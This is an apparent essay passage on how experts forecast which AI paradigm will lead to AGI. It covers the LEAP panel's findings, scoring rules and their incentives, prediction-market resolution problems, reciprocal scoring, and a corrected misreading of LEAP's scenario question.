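Even if a debate led experts to agree, a lot of uncertainty would remain, because they aren't sure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, LEAP, of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer regular surveys about AI. On many questions they give a range as well as a central estimate. Across those questions, differences between experts made up 51% of the total variation, and uncertainty within each expert's forecast the other 49%.

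The calculation treats all the forecasts as one large pool. Its variance, the usual measure of spread, has two parts:

total variance = average variance within a forecast + variance between central estimates.

Two experts might forecast what share of leading models will use recurrent layers in 2030. One has a central estimate of 30% and the other 50%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100, and the variance between 30 and 50 is also 100, so disagreement between the experts accounts for half the total variance, much as in the LEAP panel. The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of the square root of 200, or about 14 points. If the experts talked until both settled on 40%, without becoming any surer of it, the standard deviation would fall to 10, a reduction of less than a third.

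Experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small, rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. But individuals differed a great deal. A quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. Someone organising a debate would therefore cover the range of opinion better by asking experts for their probabilities first and inviting people from both ends than by inviting one person from each profession.

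The averages may not apply to forecasts about paradigms. LEAP's early questions covered topics such as electricity use and working hours, and the broadest was whether AI progress would be slow, moderate or rapid. People may well be less sure about which architecture will replace the transformer than about how much electricity AI will use.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies tested whether experts argue better about AI paradigms with numbers than without them. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration were about catastrophes, and everyone in them gave probabilities, so no group debated the same questions in words alone. We therefore can't tell whether the numbers contributed to the lack of convergence or to what the participants learned about one another, since they would have learned something from eight weeks of discussion anyway.

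For now, the best reason to use numbers in a dispute about paradigms is that they can show where the experts disagree, as the arithmetic for A and B does. Two earlier attempts to reach agreement by using numbers had discouraging results, though they were on a different topic.

Researchers could test directly and fairly cheaply whether numbers help experts understand each other, without waiting for AGI. They could recruit a hundred pairs of experts who disagree about whether LLMs are sufficient for AGI and give every pair the same list of narrower claims to discuss. Half of the pairs, chosen at random, would exchange probabilities, and the other half would use only words. Afterwards each person would predict how their partner would answer a set of new questions. If the pairs that exchanged probabilities predicted better, numbers would have helped them understand each other.

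### Anchoring and deference

Numbers could also make a disagreement worse by giving people something to copy. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A figure from a famous AI researcher could presumably sway people's estimates too.

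People also defer to one another on purpose. The critic who gave 3% to the extreme version of a sudden jump called that number an inside view, meaning one based on the critic's own reasons. In a formal forecast, the critic would have gone slightly higher out of deference to people who think the scenario more likely. This is sensible for one person, but if everyone does it, a few people's opinions can count many times. If one prominent researcher gives a new paradigm 80% and four others each give it 20%, the average is 32%. If the four then move halfway towards the prominent researcher, they each report 50%, and the average rises to 56% even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

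In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts such as crime figures several times. Students who saw other people's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but as a group they did not become more accurate.

Later work suggests that the harm from sharing estimates depends on who sees whose. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that sharing estimates made a group's average more accurate when everyone in the network had equal influence. When one person was at the centre, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. Public debate about AI looks more like the centralised network, because a few laboratory heads and prize-winning scientists get most of the attention.

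Avoiding numbers wouldn't remove this influence, since LeCun's "never" can sway people as much as any percentage. The tournament's participants saw one another's figures for months and barely changed their own, so people with settled views seem hard to anchor. Students and funders who have no view yet are probably easier to anchor.

A simple precaution is for everyone to write down a forecast before seeing anyone else's, as the tournament's participants did in its first stage. They can then each publish two numbers, one based on their own reasons and one that also takes other people's views into account. In the example above, the four followers would report "20% on my own reasons, 50% after deferring". A reader can average the first set to summarize what the five people concluded independently, which gives 32%, and use the second set to see what probability each of them would now bet on.

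## Whether these forecasts can be scored

A scoring rule is a formula that compares a published forecast with what happened by turning the probability and the outcome into a penalty. The formulas are simple, but few outcomes are available for forecasts about AI paradigms, and some questions may never have one.

### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared gap used earlier to measure accuracy. If a forecaster reports a probability q, and the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no,

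Brier score = (outcome − q)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability she gave to what happened:

log score = −ln(q) on a yes, and −ln(1 − q) on a no.

A lower log score is also better. The two rules differ most on forecasts near 0% or 100%. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, but her log score is infinite, and no number of good forecasts can bring her average back down.

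Both rules reward honesty. If her real credence is p, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q = p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The same is true under the log score. Her expected score is then −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q = p.

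Other reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. Suppose the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square. A forecaster with a credence of 60% would expect a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48, if she reported 60%. She would expect only 0.40 if she reported 100%, so the rule would encourage people to exaggerate.

Prizes can also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even under a good scoring rule. In a contest on whether transformers will lead, where only the best Brier score wins a prize, a forecaster might believe the chance is 80% and know that all her rivals have said 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if transformers don't lead, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 91% would raise her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate, because she would then beat her rivals if transformers do lead.

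### What one outcome can show

The two forecasting sites with questions about the Frankle and Rush wager have given 98% and 64% to transformers still leading on 1 January 2027. These are the scores each forecast would get:

| | Forecast of 98% | Forecast of 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on a yes | 0.0004 | 0.13 |
| Brier score on a no | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Log score on a yes | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Log score on a no | 3.91 | 1.02 |

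A yes would be only weak evidence for the first forecaster, even though the second's Brier score would be more than 300 times the first's. How strongly an outcome favours one forecaster depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two gave it. (The gap between their log scores is the logarithm of this ratio.) A yes favours the first by 0.98 / 0.64, or about 1.5, while a no favours the second by 0.36 / 0.02, or 18. A reader who trusted both equally beforehand should be about 60% confident in the first after a yes, and about 95% confident in the second after a no. Both forecasters consider a yes more likely, so the outcome they expect is also the one that would do less to distinguish them.

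How many questions would it take to do better? Suppose the two kept giving 98% and 64% to a series of independent questions, and 98% was correct each time. The average logarithm of the ratio per question would be

0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.64) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.36) = 0.36.

Odds of 20 to 1 have a natural logarithm of about 3, so if 98% was correct, it would take about eight questions to favour the first forecaster that strongly. If 64% was correct, four would usually be enough to favour the second. These two forecasts are far apart, and separating a forecaster who says 98% from one who says 90% would take nearly sixty questions if 98% was correct.

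Calibration takes even more, because there is no rival forecast to compare with. If n independent events each have a probability p, the share that happens will usually fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p, where "usually" means 95% of the time. To check to within ten percentage points whether someone's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, we need about 81 of them, and to within five points about 323. One event tells us almost nothing about calibration, apart from the rare case in which something happens that a forecaster called nearly impossible.

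Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, since anyone can get an excellent Brier score by answering only questions with obvious answers. The public forecasting site GJ Open partly corrects for this, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, by ranking people on how much more accurate they were than the crowd on the same questions, so a person who said 98% when the crowd also said 98% gets no credit.

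### Why paradigms supply so few outcomes

A question writer could try to reach 81 by asking whether transformers will lead on 81 different benchmarks. The trouble is that the answers would mostly stand or fall together. If n outcomes have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty benchmarks are worth 1.9 independent questions, and a thousand are worth just under two. Asking the same question every January helps less than it seems to, because a single takeover in 2028 would also decide most of the later years.

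The other obvious way to collect outcomes is to wait, but definitions can change in the meantime. After trading had begun on the Manifold market about tweaking LLMs, its creator explained in a comment that an AGI built on something like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, would count as a No even if it used a language model to write its text. People who had already bet had been forecasting a vaguer claim, and the ordinary meaning of "language model" could change by more than that over twenty years.

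Some questions have resolution criteria that don't fit them. The Manifold market on whether transformers are the last technology needed offers four answers, but its criteria explain only when it resolves to yes or no. The criteria are labelled as AI-generated and of "low weight". They also depend on what turned out to be essential for reaching AGI, so nobody can apply them if there is no AGI by 2030, when the market is due to close.

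### Conditional questions

Claims about the first AGI have a further problem, because a forecast conditional on AGI gets no score if AGI never comes. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score, but the expected penalty for carelessness is small when the forecaster thinks AGI is unlikely. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance, and reports 95% instead of her real 85% for "the first AGI will use deep learning", worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.10 × 0.10², or 0.001.

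The forecasts that do get scored aren't a fair sample either, because for many years they would include only those that applied to an early AGI. If AGI arrives in 2029, it will probably resemble today's systems, and forecasters who favored language models will score well. Those who correctly predicted an unfamiliar design arriving in 2060 would have to wait three decades longer to be proved right.

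Replacing a conditional forecast with two unconditional ones avoids cancelled questions, but the scores can fail to show whose conditional forecast was better. Suppose forecasters A and B both give 50% to AGI by the end of 2040. A gives 30% to "AGI by then, based on a language model", and B gives 5%. If there is no AGI by then, both claims are false, and on the second claim A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.0025. B did better only because AGI didn't arrive, which both considered equally likely, so the scores are no evidence about whether A's conditional 60% or B's conditional 10% was closer to the truth.

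Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as forecasts about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are most likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

The same can happen with paradigms. Someone might give AGI by 2035 a 15% chance if a leading laboratory abandons transformers by 2028, and a 30% chance if none does. She may think a laboratory would abandon transformers only if progress had stalled, not that abandoning them would delay AGI. Karger and colleagues avoid this confusion by asking what would happen if the change took place immediately and everything else stayed the same. Decision-makers want that question answered, but nobody can observe the answer.

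### A market that can hardly resolve to No

Isaac King's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, the Manifold market on whether any possible LLM would count as an AGI, has a related defect. It will resolve once there is broad consensus on the answer, and King expects to wait until after AGI, when people understand intelligence much better. One example would be enough for a Yes, but a No requires agreement that no LLM the world's computing power could have trained and run, including the ones nobody built, would have counted as an AGI. The traders who doubted that the market could ever resolve to No therefore raised a reasonable objection.

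A good theory of intelligence might one day show that language models have a hard limit, which would let the question resolve no. But if the traders are nearly right that it can only resolve yes, no scoring rule can reward honest forecasts. Someone who reports 99% will almost certainly get either an excellent score or no score, so she has no reason to report 60%, even if she believes it.

The two biases that King warned about could move the price a long way. Suppose a trader who fears that AGI would kill everyone is 50% sure of Yes but thinks her winnings would be worth only half as much to her in a world where LLMs can reach AGI. The price at which she would be indifferent between the two sides is

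(0.50 × 0.5) / (0.50 × 0.5 + 0.50) = 33%.

The earlier payout on a Yes has the opposite effect. Suppose another trader is 50% sure, has no such fears, and can earn 5% a year on her mana in other markets. In 2025 she expects a Yes to pay out after ten years and a No only when the market closes in 2100. A Yes share is then worth 0.50 / 1.05¹⁰ to her, or 31% of its payout, and a No share is worth about 1%. She would buy Yes below 31% and No only if Yes costs more than about 99%. At any price in between she does best not to trade, so she won't correct the price even if she thinks it is wrong. She could buy a share and sell it early, but then she would be forecasting what later traders will pay.

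The price on Manifold has moved a lot. It was 61% on 20 September 2024, 48% by 15 December and 75% on 3 April 2025. A single purchase of 500 mana once moved it from 40% to 65%.

Manifold's market on tweaking LLMs at least has criteria for resolving No. It resolves No if passing an AGI benchmark requires a model not based on LLMs, if the AI community agrees that refining existing models can't produce AGI, or if a breakthrough clearly separate from LLMs achieves AGI. The third outcome would show that another approach reached AGI first, but not that LLMs couldn't have reached it later. The market's duration will also be extended as needed, so someone who correctly bets against LLMs could wait indefinitely for a payout.

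### Short-term indicators

One remedy is to score forecasts of nearer events that bear on the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its LEAP surveys. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The institute reports that on 8 May, more than seven months before the end of the year, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

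An earlier survey had a similar result on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from newer results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

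These questions resolved within months, and the forecasts were wrong by enough to be informative. But the questions were about what AI can do, and the answers are often compatible with both sides of a dispute over paradigms. A high score on a coding benchmark, for example, isn't evidence against LeCun's view, because he already expects language models to get better at code. An indicator tests a claim about paradigms only if the claim's supporters and opponents give the indicator different probabilities in advance.

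Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The persuasion tournament supports this, since short-term accuracy didn't track long-term views.

### Named judges

When no measurement will settle a question, its author can name a person or panel to decide it. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* copies a LEAP question that uses both a measurement and a panel. The answer will come from a future edition of a study by the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, or from a similar study chosen by a panel that the institute behind LEAP appoints. The panel can therefore replace the original study if it ends.

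Judges can also settle matters of definition. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave 80%. Counting the panellists' votes avoids an argument over whether some future system meets the definition.

But the panel must still exist when the vote is due. According to a summary posted under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the surveys will continue through 2028. A question that depends on the panel's opinion in 2030, or at any time up to 2100, needs an institution that lasts longer than the original project and a rule for replacing members. Forecasters also have to allow for the chance that the judges make a mistake or that later members use "AGI" differently.

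### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring is a more radical remedy because it does not need an outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two groups, and ask each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. Whoever comes closest earns the most. The organisers can pay out as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about the year 2100 or a policy that no government will adopt.

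This would produce honest forecasts if you expect the other group to work hard at finding the truth, because your best guess at their answer is then your own best estimate of the truth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to pick it.

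Forecasters could also converge on other answers, though. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and the prize is large enough, only the third case is stable.

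The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for the best Brier scores, the reciprocal group could win by matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win only by lottery. The median error on the main measure, adjusted so that lower is better, was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. On a second measure, which used the whole range each person gave, the reciprocal group was somewhat less accurate than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61).

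This shows that predicting other people's forecasts can motivate ordinary participants about as well as predicting the truth, but not that the method works for questions about paradigms. The superforecasters whose answers served as the target were competing for accuracy on questions that would resolve within weeks, so their answers would soon be checked against what happened. With a question about the first AGI, each group would be predicting the answers of another group that is no more able to check them than it is.

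The method also penalises dissent. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the first AGI won't be a language model, but expects the other group's median to be 40%, she does best by reporting 40%. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem for private information and recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help less when a researcher knows about an unpublished architecture or has better judgement than her colleagues about which ideas are promising, and those are the people we would most like to hear from about the next paradigm.

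They also suggest precautions against laziness and collusion, such as judging people's written reasons and keeping team membership anonymous. None of these would reveal whether the consensus is right. Reciprocal scores can usefully show who understands what well-informed people think, but forecasters who all share their field's mistake would still get excellent scores.

### The LEAP scenario question

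Forecasts of other people's answers can also confuse readers. LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant, while in the rapid one it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. Participants predicted what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

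The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues published the results on 10 November 2025 and wrote that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. The announcement also presented the figures as chances, but didn't mention that each scenario only had to be the closest of the three.

Bouchard, who wrote the post on the AI bubble discussed earlier, objected to both points. The institute quickly accepted the objection about the missing qualification, but the other took longer to explain. In a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, Bouchard pointed out that a participant who expected 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that figure. The answer is a predicted share of votes, and it can't be turned into a probability without more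 information. For example, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

titotal, another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed, discussed the problem with the institute, and later published a detailed explanation. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. The new text states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction in the announcement.

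A worked example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a participant gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to choose "rapid", because some people are easily impressed. The average share she expects is

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20% = 27%.

So she should answer 27%, nearly three times her probability. The institute scores these answers by squared error, which rewards reporting the average. If it used absolute error instead, she should report the share she thinks more likely, which is 20%.

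We can run the calculation backwards to see what the published 23% might mean. If everyone expected a share t of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was the right description and a share f when it wasn't, their average probability would be

(23% − f) / (t − f).

If the panel is always unanimous and correct, this is 23%. If t is 80%, it is about 19% when f is 10% and 5% when f is 20%. Nobody asked participants for t or f, so the 23% is compatible with all three values.

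Participants may not have answered the question as written. David Mathers, the commenter from the dispute over the AAAI survey, had taken part as a superforecaster and said he had misread it. He took a share for a probability, and the report made the same mistake. Other participants probably did too, and correcting the report's wording won't change the answers they gave.

Ezra Karger, who worked on both reciprocal scoring and LEAP, defended the question's design. He argued that a direct question about the probability of rapid progress could not be scored, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. He added that asking about the panel separates a participant's own stubborn opinion from what she expects her peers to conclude. He also thought the error had little effect on the report's findings, most of which rest on other questions. His arguments are good reasons to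 include a question about the panel, but not to leave out the direct one. titotal suggested asking both, so that the panel question could be scored and the direct question would show what people believe.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, used similar scenarios and again relied on an expert panel, but it asked participants for the probability that the panel would judge each scenario the best match. The economists gave averages of 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. These are probabilities, though strictly they are about the panel's verdict. We can't attribute the drop from 23% to 14% to the new wording, because the two surveys had different participants.

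### What a scorable forecast contains

A forecast about paradigms that someone else can score needs more than a claim and a percentage:

- A rule for classifying systems, including the awkward ones. For the transformer, it has to cover hybrids and linear attention.
- A date by which both yes and no are possible, and a rule for ties and for models whose developers keep the design secret.
- A source or judge that settles the outcome, with a replacement in case the first one is no longer available.
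- A probability of that outcome, and the date on which the forecaster gave it. If she predicts a share or a score instead, she has to label it as one.
- For a conditional forecast, a statement of what happens if the condition fails, along with the forecaster's probability that it will be met.

Here is an invented forecast that meets these requirements: "In the open-weight model ranked highest on our named leaderboard on 31 January 2028, at least half of the layers that mix information between tokens will use standard attention. Linear attention doesn't count, and we will judge this from the model's published code. If two models tie, we will use the one released first. If the leaderboard has closed, the first available person on our agreed list of three judges will choose a replacement leaderboard. I give this a 55% probability as of 7 October 2026."

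A 55% forecast about a specific design by a specific date will have a Brier score of about 0.20 if the answer is yes and 0.30 if it is no. The forecaster could write a dozen more like it, on different designs and dates, before the first one resolves. For a claim like "language models are sufficient for AGI", she has to forecast what named judges will conclude about it, or give probabilities for consequences that should appear by a certain date if the claim is true.
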